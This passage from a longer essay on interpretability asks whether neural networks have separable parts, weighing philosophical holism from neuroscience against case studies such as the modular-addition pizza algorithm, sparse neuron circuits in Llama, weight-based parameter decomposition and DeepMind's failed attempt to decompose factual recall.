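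Wolfram's argument is stronger as a claim about probability. If most of the programs that perform a given task are unstructured, and training picks more or less at random among those it can reach, then most trained networks would be unstructured too. This depends on how training selects programs, and the experiments are limited evidence on that. The grids are tiny, and Wolfram calls them "a fairly extreme idealization" of networks. They were trained by random mutation, whereas networks are usually trained by calculating how each weight should change. The judgement that the solutions contain no mechanism also rests mostly on looking at pictures of them. A systematic search for parts, which is feasible in systems this small, could establish whether the solutions themselves lack them.

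Dmitry takes the opposite view of which algorithms training selects. Nobody can prove much about arbitrary programs, but engineers formally verify important ones, including versions of the Linux kernel, because programs that people write are a special class. Dmitry expects the algorithms that networks learn to be special in a similar way, and not as scrambled as a program could be. This is reasonable, but the comparison is imperfect because engineers try to write readable programs, while training doesn't optimize for readability.

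Wolfram also leaves some room for parts. He argues that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, in which simple regularities hold. He is unsure whether the pockets in a trained network have anything to do with what people want to know about it.

### Parts that depend on everything else

The philosophical argument about brains is based on what neuroscientists have found, so it does not depend on a failure to find parts. In the 2013 paper *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that explanation by mechanisms amounts to localization and decomposition, and that systems neuroscience contains good explanations that use neither. Those explanations rely on the overall pattern of connections and the way activity develops across it. They cover phenomena including cognitive abilities and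 disorders such as schizophrenia.

Rathkopf's version concerns any large collection of interacting components. Rathkopf holds that the useful quantities describe the network as a whole, such as the average number of steps between two nodes, or the share of shortest routes that pass through a given node. The first helps explain how fast a disease spreads through a population, and the second how traffic flows. Studying each person or junction alone and adding up the results would not reveal either quantity.

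Burnston reconstructs these arguments as holist inferences and finds a hidden premise in them. The holists argue that three properties are incompatible with decomposition. A part's function can change with events outside the part (context sensitivity), and it can depend on precisely timed interactions with other parts (interactive dynamics) and on the shape of the whole network (network dependence).

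The arguments tacitly assume that decomposition means what Burnston calls atomism, which combines two principles. The first, intrinsicality, holds that one should be able to specify a part's function with little reference to the rest of the system. Changes in the part's surroundings may stop it from working, but they should not change its function. The second, priority, holds that explanation runs from the parts to the whole, so investigators should find out what each part does before considering how the parts interact. Together, the principles imply that each part has one fixed function and that a system can do new things only by recombining these functions.

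Burnston agrees that the three properties refute atomism. For example, 94% of cells in the monkey visual area MT respond to depth, although textbooks describe the area as representing only motion. Dividing the area into a motion section and a depth section wouldn't give each section a single function, because the map of depth preferences cuts across the map of motion preferences.

Burnston denies that decomposition depends on atomism. The alternative, contextualism, requires that one can say what function a part performs within a given context, and that different parts differ in how their functions vary across contexts. Brain areas MT and V4 both represent several kinds of visual information, but not the same kinds in the same circumstances, so they count as different parts.

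A study of monkeys by Canolty and colleagues shows how this could work physically. In one task the monkeys reached for a target, and in the other they moved a computer cursor by changing the electrical activity picked up by an electrode in their brains. The researchers placed the electrode over motor cortex cells that took part in the reaching, so the same cells served both tasks. They recorded when each cell fired relative to the beta rhythm, a background electrical oscillation of 12 to 30 cycles per second. Each cell's relationship to the rhythm was stable within a task but differed between tasks.

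Burnston calls this multiplexing, by analogy with radio, where listeners pick out a signal by its carrier frequency. The same cells contribute to arm movement in one setting and to cursor movement in the other, and the rhythm helps to distinguish the two. The holists' warnings all apply to these cells, but we can still say what the cells do in each task.

Most of the studies Burnston describes are correlational, so the rhythms might accompany a change of function without causing it. But when Spellman and colleagues used light to disrupt the synchrony between two areas of rats' brains, the rats became worse at storing memories.

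A study by Watrous, Ekstrom and colleagues also bears directly on Rathkopf's claim. Volunteers drove a virtual friend from shop to shop, and were later asked which shops were close together or in what order they had visited them. Three brain regions synchronised during both kinds of question, at 1 to 4 cycles per second for place and 7 to 10 for order. The researchers then calculated the kind of whole-network quantities that Rathkopf has in mind. The medial temporal lobe was the most connected region for both kinds of question, while parietal areas were more central for place and prefrontal areas for order. These measurements helped the researchers assign functions to individual regions, and they proposed that the medial temporal lobe coordinates the others.

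Burnston's argument shows that the holist inference is invalid, but not that its conclusion is false. As Burnston acknowledges, the argument does not establish that all systems decompose. For neural networks, it means that evidence of context-sensitivity, such as the BERT neuron whose pattern changed with the dataset, is not enough by itself to show that a network is an integrated system.

### How many contexts are too many?

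A holist can reply that contextualism saves decomposition by making it trivial. The follow-up to Silberstein and Chemero's paper presents this objection as a dilemma for mechanists. If they insist on localization and decomposition, their account is false of many biological systems. If they loosen the two ideas until they fit, the account becomes trivial, and mechanists and holists describe the same facts in different words.

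Burnston's answer in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* includes a substantive test. When a system reorganises itself for a new context, there should be a discoverable mechanism that recognises the context and carries out the reorganisation. Burnston illustrates this with Plinko, a game in which a ball drops through an array of pegs. Suppose a hidden lever rearranges the pegs into corridors and clearings. The ball's possible paths now depend on the whole board's layout, but the lever explains the new layout, and each bounce is still an ordinary collision between a ball and a peg. In the letter experiment by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto, the gating network plays the role of the lever in an artificial system.

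The function *f* shows both why the holists' complaint has force and how to answer it. Fix the values of *c* and *d*, and look at how the answer then depends on *a* and *b*:

| Context | Job of the pair *a*, *b* |
|---|---|
| *c* and *d* both 0 | answer 1 if both *a* and *b* are 1 |
| exactly one of *c* and *d* is 1 | answer 1 if at least one of *a* and *b* is 1 |
| *c* and *d* both 1 | no influence, the answer is always 1 |

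Within each context, *a* and *b* act together through a single bit, though no single bit works for all contexts. But every function with a one-bit output has such a bit once all the other inputs are fixed, because the output itself then depends only on *a* and *b*. If every setting of the other inputs may count as a separate context, contextual decomposition is guaranteed and therefore uninformative.

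The table for *f* also shows that the pair does only three jobs across the four settings of *c* and *d*, and that the number of 1s among *c* and *d* determines which. A function of ten inputs whose outputs someone fixed by tossing coins has no such rule. For each of the 256 settings of the other eight inputs, the pair computes one of the 16 possible functions from two bits to one, so describing its job requires the complete table of outputs.

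The same problem arises for networks whose output is a weighted sum as long as the same neurons stay active. A single layer of 20 neurons can have more than a million patterns of active and inactive neurons, given at least 20 inputs. Treating each pattern as a context would make any such network decomposable. A decomposition should count as contextual only if the contexts are few compared with the inputs and some rule or mechanism identifies which one applies. Burnston similarly says that investigators must discover which changes of context alter a part's function and which do not. For example, area MT represents depth whether an object is moving or still, so one generalisation covers both cases.

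Burnston starts from brain areas that anatomists have already marked out and asks what they do in different contexts. De Wit and Matheson (2022) defend a more radical contextualism in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*. They argue that the division of the brain into areas is itself unstable, as is the matching of computations to areas. If they are right, nobody can draw up a table like the one for *f*, because its rows would have no fixed pair to describe.

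Artificial networks are harder to divide into parts than brains in one respect, because they have no accepted equivalent of brain areas. But their fixed weights are an advantage. If parameter decomposition succeeds in splitting the weights into components, the division holds in every context, and only the set of components that matter varies.

Burnston's own concession goes further than either of these worries. If a mechanism behaves as it does only because of something outside it, investigators can widen the mechanism to include that influence, but the influence may depend on something else, and so on. Hüttemann and Love raised this as an objection, and Burnston accepts that some systems might be "so causally integrated" that the widening never reaches a natural stopping point. In that case nobody could separate a mechanism from its surroundings, even within one context. Burnston thinks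 this has to be settled system by system, and suggests two things that could stop the regress in brains. Periods of weak beta rhythm may reset a group of cells between tasks, and a highly connected set of hub regions may decide which of several competing networks becomes active.

In a network that processes its input in a fixed number of layers, widening the mechanism always stops somewhere, because nothing earlier than the input affects the result. But it may stop only when the mechanism includes the entire network. The useful question is therefore how much of the network must be included to account for a given behaviour, and general arguments about complexity cannot establish this. If a small fraction of the components is enough, the rest of the network lies outside the mechanism for that behaviour. If most behaviours require nearly all the components, and this remains true under other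 reasonable choices of parts, the network comes close to Burnston's exception.

### Are networks easier to study than brains?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to skeptics who think interpretability cannot succeed in any meaningful sense. Some argue that good performance and interpretability conflict, and others that faithful explanations must grow more complex along with the systems they explain, until they are useless. Potts answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study.

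The first half of this is right in that researchers can read every activation in a network, change any weight and rerun the same input as often as they like. Canolty and colleagues could do none of this with a monkey's motor cortex. But nobody designed the trained weights, so we can't assume a network's parts are orderly just because people built it. The success of biology is also weaker support than it seems, because Simon's evolutionary reason for expecting separable parts does not apply to training.

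Potts concedes that the sceptics may be right about current approaches, and treats their objection as a reason to look for better ones. This responds to the objection as a claim about the limits of the tools. Better access to a network makes researchers more likely to find its parts if it has any, but does not make the network more likely to have them. It also means that a thorough search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against parts in a neural network than in a brain, where neuroscientists can always suspect that their instruments missed something.

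## Have computations that looked inseparable been taken apart later?

If researchers have often found parts in computations where they could not find any for years, one more failed search is weak evidence that a network has none. At least three such cases are well documented. They involve a layer of neurons in small networks that do arithmetic, the single neurons of a language model, and attention computations that several heads share.

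### Addition by adding up rectangles

The arithmetic is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, numbered 0 to 58, 40 + 30 is 11. Small networks learn this task perfectly, and researchers like to study them because there are only 3,481 input pairs to check.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out most of the procedure that a network had learned for modular addition, and Zhong and colleagues found that some networks used a variant, which they called the "pizza" algorithm. Both groups could describe the inputs and outputs of their networks' middle layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues determined what the layer did by running it on every pair of numbers, but the resulting description is no shorter than the layer itself.

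*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this layer for networks that use the pizza algorithm. These networks place the numbers on a circle. At frequency 12, for example, each number sits 12/59 of the way round from the one before. If *k* is the angle of one step, then *a* sits at angle *ka* and *b* at angle *kb*. The network averages the two points, which gives a point in the direction *k*(*a* + *b*)/2, at distance |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| from the centre.

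The answer depends on the angle *k*(*a* + *b*), so the network has to double the angle of the average, which it does in the middle layer. Weighted sums of a point's coordinates cannot double its angle, so the doubling must come from the layer's only other step, in which neurons turn negative totals into zero. The network then gives each candidate answer *c* the score |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct, and adds up the scores from several frequencies.

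Yip and colleagues made progress by describing each neuron's weights as waves, with a frequency and a phase (how far the wave is shifted along). For most neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variation in the input and more than 98% of the variation in the output weights. The phase of a neuron's output wave was almost exactly twice the phase φ of its input wave, and the phases of different neurons spread fairly evenly around the circle. If *s* stands for *k*(*a* + *b*)/2, a neuron with phase φ therefore adds roughly max(0, cos(*s* + φ)) × cos(*kc* + 2φ) to the score of *c*. With infinitely many neurons, the sum over neurons would become an integral over one full turn of φ:

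∫ max(0, cos(*s* + φ)) cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. To check the identity, let θ = *s* + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − δ) = cos 2θ cos δ + sin 2θ sin δ, where δ = *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*). The sine term cancels between positive and negative θ. This leaves cos δ times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over the half-turn in which cos θ is positive, which is ⅔. Over a whole turn the integral would be 0, so a layer that did not cut off negative totals would contribute nothing.

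A real network has a limited number of neurons, here 512, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles, the usual way to estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position, and therefore its height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the rectangle's width.

Yip and colleagues also proved a limit on the error of this approximation without running the network on every input. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at any point within a rectangle, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance between that point and the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases, plus a small allowance for output phases that are not exactly double, gives a limit that holds for all *a*, *b* and *c*. The time needed to calculate it grows with the number of neurons, not the number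 of input pairs. The errors below are relative to the average size of the integral, so a limit below 1 is somewhat informative. They cover only the part of each neuron's output that does the doubling, since the rest is linear and easy to summarise.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from trying every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

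The proved limits on the error are more than ten times the actual errors. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues do not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently, so their explanation covers how the layer works but not why it is so accurate.

The pizza formula also matched the network's scores less well than a simpler formula. It accounted for 86% of the variation in them, while the same formula without the factor |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| accounted for 98%. That factor is a weakness of the algorithm, because two points on opposite sides of the circle average to its centre and leave almost no signal. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, and that the phase of this response adds a term proportional to −cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This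 term favours the right answer most strongly when the two points are opposite each other. They found no pattern in the fourth-strongest frequencies.

The account also does not fit every network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and choice of training examples. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, and in another 27 the two frequencies differed in fewer than ten neurons. Among the 100, the doubling of phases held closely at all the main frequencies in 78, and the phases met the test for even spacing in 54. The rectangles still approximated the integral well in most of the 100, but the evidence is thinner for the 24 networks with ten or more mismatched neurons.

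Other researchers have since extended these results. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of this general type gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as it gets wider, even if each neuron's two input phases are random, as long as its output phase is their sum. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the winner depends on the strength and alignment of the waves at the start. The finished network takes something like a majority vote among its neurons.

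There is less agreement on how to describe the parts. Networks like Nanda's, called clock networks, were thought to work differently from pizza networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both as versions of one procedure, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. In this procedure, each neuron responds strongly to numbers at regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and groups of neurons with different intervals together identify the answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the two kinds of network only as "claimed to learn" clocks and pizzas.

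Modular multiplication came closer to being judged an integrated system. Furuta and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained on it used all frequencies, with no clear sparse structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis of addition to multiplication using discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 once multiples of 7 are dropped: 2 is 3<sup>2</sup>, 6 is 3<sup>3</sup> and 5 is 3<sup>5</sup>. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. A wave that is regular in the exponents looks irregular when plotted against the numbers themselves, and a standard frequency analysis spreads it over every frequency. Researchers who listed the numbers in their usual order would therefore see no structure even if the network had a simple one.

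### Neurons that seemed too mixed to be parts

Most neurons in the addition networks had an obvious job once someone found the right way to describe it. In language models, many researchers had given up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, which is a large part of why researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour, also had to be much larger when researchers built them from neurons instead of SAE features.

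Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced most of this difference to two choices in how researchers had made the comparison. One was which numbers to count as neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the language model used in the main experiments, each layer has 14,336 neurons. Another set of weights mixes their activations down to 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to its running total. Earlier comparisons had treated these mixed numbers as the neurons. The activations before mixing are better candidates for parts, because the nonlinear step acts on each of them separately.

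The other choice was how to score importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a component's activation in steps from its value on one input to its value on another and averages the effect on the output. This can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which holds the nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the current input. The network then behaves like a linear calculation, and one backward pass scores each neuron's contribution to the output. They used this simplified version only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

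The main test was subject–verb agreement, in four kinds of sentence:

| Where the verb comes | Start of the sentence | Choice of verb |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the subject | The parents | are / is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

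For each kind, Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and tested them on 40 new pairs. They set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived. Then they switched off the circuit and kept everything else. A good circuit preserves the preference in the first test and destroys it in the second.

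Circuits made from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the mixed numbers, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed that gap. With it, about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, which the SAE circuits could include as an extra component. Results were similar for two other models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

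Arora and colleagues also studied a two-step question, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, and they picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions looked meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer as expected. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. It is harder to explain how the model knows that Dallas is in Texas, because models may store facts differently from the way they use them.

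These results show that neurons can be good units of analysis for particular tasks, but not that each neuron has one job. The two groups that represent Dallas and Austin include a neuron that mostly responds to Houston and one that responds to words ending in "un". Each group works because its neurons' responses overlap on the right concept. A neuron that helps choose between "is" and "are" may also do something quite different in a recipe or a computer program, which the experiments did not test.

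The connections were also less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to keep over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping them.

Later work with a different model suggests that the choice of scoring method has little effect on which neurons form the core of such a circuit, but more effect on which lower-ranked neurons are included. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit of 18 neurons in Pythia-1B. All 18 were among the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients. In another comparison of two scoring methods, 42 of the top 50 neurons were the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024. If two reasonable methods disagree about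 most of a long list, the neurons near the bottom of it are weak evidence of what the network uses.

### Attention shared between heads

Attention heads are built into the architecture, so they are also candidates for a network's parts. For each position in a text, a head computes a query, which represents what to look for, and compares it with a key at that position and at every earlier one. The closer the match, the more information the head takes from the matching position. Heads sometimes have a recognisable role, but several can also share one computation, and methods that decompose activations have had difficulty with this. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for parts in the weights instead, where a single component can span all the heads in a layer.

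They trained a language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters, then decomposed its 24 main weight matrices, leaving out those that turn words into activations and back. They turned each of the four conditions described earlier (components that add up to the original weights, few that matter on any input, those few being enough, and simplicity) into a training objective for the decomposition.

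Bushnaq and colleagues keep the components simple by allowing each one to read only one direction in its input and write one direction in its output. A small added penalty on frequent use encourages a component with two unrelated jobs to split. They put whatever the components miss in each matrix into a leftover component, so that everything adds up to the original matrix. They keep this leftover small and always count it as unimportant.

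The other two conditions depend on a second network, which gives each component an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. Training pushes these numbers down, so that few components count as important. A masking rule then stops it from pushing them too far. In each test, every component is multiplied by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with importance 1 always stays fully on. A component with importance 0 can be on, off or anything in between, and the network's predictions should hardly change. With an importance of 0.4, it can vary between 0.4 and 1.

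A simpler rule would keep the important components and switch off the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that this is too easy to satisfy. Someone could invent a separate component for each sentence in the training data, count it as important only for that sentence, and choose it to give the right output. These components would reproduce the training data perfectly without revealing anything about the network. The masking rule prevents this because components made for other sentences may also be switched on, which spoils the output. If two components cancel each other, the rule also requires both to count as important, because removing only one changes the output.

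There are too many combinations of *r* to test them all. Testing random combinations gives a good idea of the average case but can badly underestimate how bad the worst case is. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also use an adversary, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the values of *r* to make the predictions as bad as possible. When they trained without one, an adversary could later find combinations that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

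Bushnaq and colleagues use the example sentence "The princess lost her crown". The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Using the simple rule, they found six components that raised this probability to 0.895 on their own and formed two neat pathways. One passed on the fact that the princess is female, and the other recognised a verb that a pronoun might follow. But when an adversary was free to vary the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that used the adversary from the start kept 150 components, and with these the probability under attack was 0.443. The six components can produce "her", but they can't suppress computations that would produce other words.

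Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem probably affects much of the published work on circuits. Arora and colleagues tested their neurons with the rest of the model held at average values, which is only one of very many possible settings, so it is unclear how their circuits would perform against an adversary. But the strictest test may be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive parts add small random disturbances that normally cancel out. An adversary could switch off only the negative ones, and the rest would add up to a large error even if the decomposition were correct. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same values of *r* for many texts at once during evaluation. They have not settled how much robustness to demand.

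The method produced about 10,000 components in active use, of which about 205 mattered at a typical position. One behaviour it recovered was attention to the previous token (tokens are the units of text the model processes). In the second layer, one head directs about 60% of its attention there, and most of the other five show some of the same tendency. Bushnaq and colleagues found a single query component and a single key component, both active almost all the time, that interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it, while removing other query components had little effect. The heads also seemed to fetch largely different information from the previous token, although the evidence for this was weak.

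Here the part does not match any single head. Someone who examined the heads one at a time would have correctly found that none of them contains the behaviour, and could easily have concluded that it had no location.

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the components to edit the model by hand so that it would turn every text emoticon into a surprised face, a colon followed by the letter "o". They found a component that was active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, and replaced the direction it wrote with one that makes "o" more likely. They couldn't make "o" more likely after every colon, because most colons aren't part of emoticons. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

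Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the same matrix from examples. With ten examples, the trained adjustment disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the data more. With 947 examples, it did better on both. They call their example cherry-picked, because they chose emoticons after seeing that a few components seemed to deal with nothing else. The edit shows that the decomposition contains at least one component with a fairly separate function.

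### What the weight decomposition takes for granted

In their method, Bushnaq and colleagues "take for granted" that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least does not use them all equally. Otherwise, they think, the network would not be modular, and "networks simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units". They regard components that meet their conditions as strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that one would first have to "accept philosophically" that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. In toy networks, researchers can plant the mechanisms, so they know what the method should find.

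This assumption doesn't make the result circular. If a network needed everything on every input, training could not have reduced the importances without ruining the predictions. The method would have returned either a long list of components that always matter or a poor copy of the network. Instead, only about 2% of the components matter at a typical position, which is some evidence that the assumption holds for this model.

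The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the copy matches the original. With only the important components switched on, the rebuilt model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12% of its training. With random values of *r*, it does about as well as the original did after 27%. After 20 steps of adjustment, the adversary had made the predictions moderately different from the original's, and after 160 steps they had almost nothing in common. The model therefore has a sparse decomposition if the error *e* may be fairly large, but the experiment does not establish whether it has one for a small *e*.

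The assumption is also stronger than separability requires, because two mechanisms in a network could be distinct and always active, like the spring and escapement of a clock. A method that tells parts apart by when they are needed would have no basis for separating them unless they lay in different weight matrices, as the query and key components for the previous token do. If such a method finds no separate parts, the network may still have parts that are always active.

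If the active parts of a decomposition vary with the context, it also needs a rule for when each part is active. Here the rule is the second network, which assigns the importances. Based on the sizes Bushnaq and colleagues give, its eight layers contain about 400 million weights, roughly six times as many as the whole model under study. People can often guess when a single component matters by reading the texts where it does, but the complete rule is not simple.

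Even if we had a perfect set of components, we would still need to know how they combine. Bushnaq and colleagues measure how strongly one component influenced another on a particular text, but this measurement does not describe the calculation that links them. Many components send signals to the same neurons, and each neuron adds up everything it receives before applying its nonlinear step. One component's effect can therefore depend on many others, as the holists would expect.

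To get a first idea of how bad this is, they made a table much like Simon's, with components as rows and columns. An entry is large if two components tend to send strong signals to the same neurons at the same time. Most entries were small. Many of the large ones formed blocks along the diagonal, among components that a separate procedure had already grouped together. Others formed stripes, because a few components interact with almost everything. The second layer had especially many interactions, possibly because the decomposition had gone wrong there. They stress that the measure is crude and does not show how much the interactions affect the model's predictions.

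They also have a theoretical reason to expect few interactions. If a network looks up the city of the Eiffel Tower and adds up months in the same layer, any interference between the two computations produces mistakes, which training works against. This argument is plausible for unrelated computations, but it gives little reason to expect few interactions between closely related ones, such as those performed by the many components that deal with closing brackets.

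### What three chosen successes can show

These cases show that a computation can have parts even if capable researchers have looked for them and failed. But they give almost no idea of how often such failures are later reversed, because they were selected for being successes. The same three cases could be listed whether researchers had eventually taken apart 250 out of 300 such computations or only 3.

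Researchers add to the bias by studying the computations most likely to have separable parts. Modular addition has a tidy solution on a circle, verb agreement follows a simple rule, and Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because the components for them looked clean. A network's handling of irony or legal argument might be harder to take apart, and success with verbs is weak evidence that it can be done.

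The cases also differ in what researchers had got wrong. Many had judged that neurons were poor units for building circuits, but for subject–verb agreement this was false, and the comparisons had measured the wrong quantities. It is still true that no single head contains the attention to the previous token, but that finding lost its importance when researchers allowed a wider class of parts, D, with components that extend over several heads. In the addition networks, nobody had shown that the middle layer lacked parts. Researchers could see its neurons but had not described what each one contributed to the sum.

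None of the earlier judgements specified a class of parts, a set of inputs and an acceptable error, so deciding which of them later work overturned is partly subjective. The reasons the earlier analyses failed are more instructive. When researchers analysed mixed outputs instead of neurons, or listed numbers in an order that hid a regular wave, their results looked just as they would have if the network had no parts. A new failure to find parts deserves more weight if the researchers have checked for such mistakes.

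To find out how often computations that look inseparable are later taken apart, someone would have to list them before knowing the outcomes, then count the successes some years later.

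## Does the recall of facts have parts to find?

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), the first of five posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an attempt to work out, neuron by neuron, how a language model gets from an athlete's name to the sport the athlete plays. The attempt failed, and the researchers argued that the task explained the failure, because recalling facts gave the network no reason to have the parts they were looking for.

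### From a name to a sport

The task for the model, Pythia 2.8B, was to complete sentences like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. The team chose facts to study superposition. A model can always improve by storing one more fact, so training favors packing facts in tightly.

The team succeeded in tracing the computation as a whole. Attention heads in the first two layers combine information from the name's tokens at its last token. Five MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which consist of neurons instead of attention heads) then produce activations from which a weighted sum can identify the sport. Later heads carry the sport to the end of the sentence. The team isolated the five MLP layers, which have about 50,000 neurons, and fed them only the sum of the activations for the first name and the surname. On a filtered set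 of names, the isolated layers gave the right sport 86% of the time.

The difficulty came inside the extract, where the third post from Google DeepMind tested two hypotheses. The simpler one was that many neurons independently recognise the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan", and each outputs everything the model has stored about him. If so, the five layers should work in parallel, but performance dropped when the team replaced the signals passing from one layer to another with their averages. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The team measured how much each neuron contributed to each answer for nine facts about Michael Jordan, and found almost no correlation between facts, except for one pair that were both years.

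A further test measured where the model combines the two names. Let E be a neuron's average activation for a given kind of name, and calculate

E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(neither).

A neuron that responds only to the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that adds up evidence from each name separately scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Many of the neurons that directly supplied the sport to later heads had high scores, but their own nonlinear step typically accounted for only about 23% of the score, because earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

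Under the other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", early layers scramble each name into a pattern unrelated to the patterns for similar names, and later layers look up the scrambled pattern. This would avoid mistakes that come from adding up evidence from the first name and the surname. A neuron that does this and fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. If the hypothesis were right, nobody should be able to read the sport from the activations until the lookup begins, but a simple classifier trained on them became more accurate fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do. However, most of the layers went 60 to 70% of the way towards breaking the additive pattern, as the hypothesis predicts. The team concluded that the strict version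 was false and that a looser version was very hard to test.

They did find one neuron with a partly recognisable function. It was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time. Holding its activation at the average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to unrelated text, such as "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

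After six or seven person-months, the team stopped. They proposed treating the five layers as a black box, much as researchers already treat the table that gives each token its first activations, and studying how later layers use the result. They guessed that the five layers had little interpretable structure left to find, but said they could not rule it out. In a review about a year later, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and took them as a reason to try other approaches, such as transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a wider one whose units are easier to interpret. Nanda still considered the work that traced the whole circuit one of the most trustworthy studies of factual recall, but noted that little later work had built on it. Nanda's recommendation to try other tools fits the view that the methods were the limit better than the team's original guess did.

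### Why memorisation might have no steps

The fourth post from Google DeepMind explains that guess by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A microfeature describes one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature applies to many examples and could help with new ones, such as a vertical edge in an image.

In a generalisation task, macrofeatures help to predict the answer, so we can hope to find them at intermediate stages of the network. In a pure memorisation task, learning old examples doesn't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for is almost no help in guessing which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A task with a useful macrofeature is not pure memorisation, because the macrofeature would help predict the answers for new examples. In pure memorisation, the network's intermediate results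 must therefore be either irrelevant macrofeatures, such as "the first name is George", or mixtures of microfeatures that have no simpler description.

We can always write such a mixture down. If a neuron's activation is 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, it represents

3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

with one term for every athlete. Each neuron is then a lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of lookup tables. The description is exact, but it works for any network on any finite set of inputs. An edge detector also has a table of this kind, but "detects vertical edges" is a better description of it. For pure memorisation, the post argues, there is no better description.

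This supports the ontological reading, though only for one class of decompositions. If D is the set of divisions into steps whose intermediate results are relevant macrofeatures, then almost by definition a network that does pure memorisation has no decomposition in D, whatever tools researchers use. The network could still have steps with distinct jobs. The hash-and-lookup scheme would have had two, although the scrambled names passing between them would have meant nothing to a reader. According to the post, the lookup might be organised in some other way, perhaps as many weak classifiers whose votes add up, but nobody knows how to search such possibilities efficiently. For these, the failure supports only the method-limit reading.

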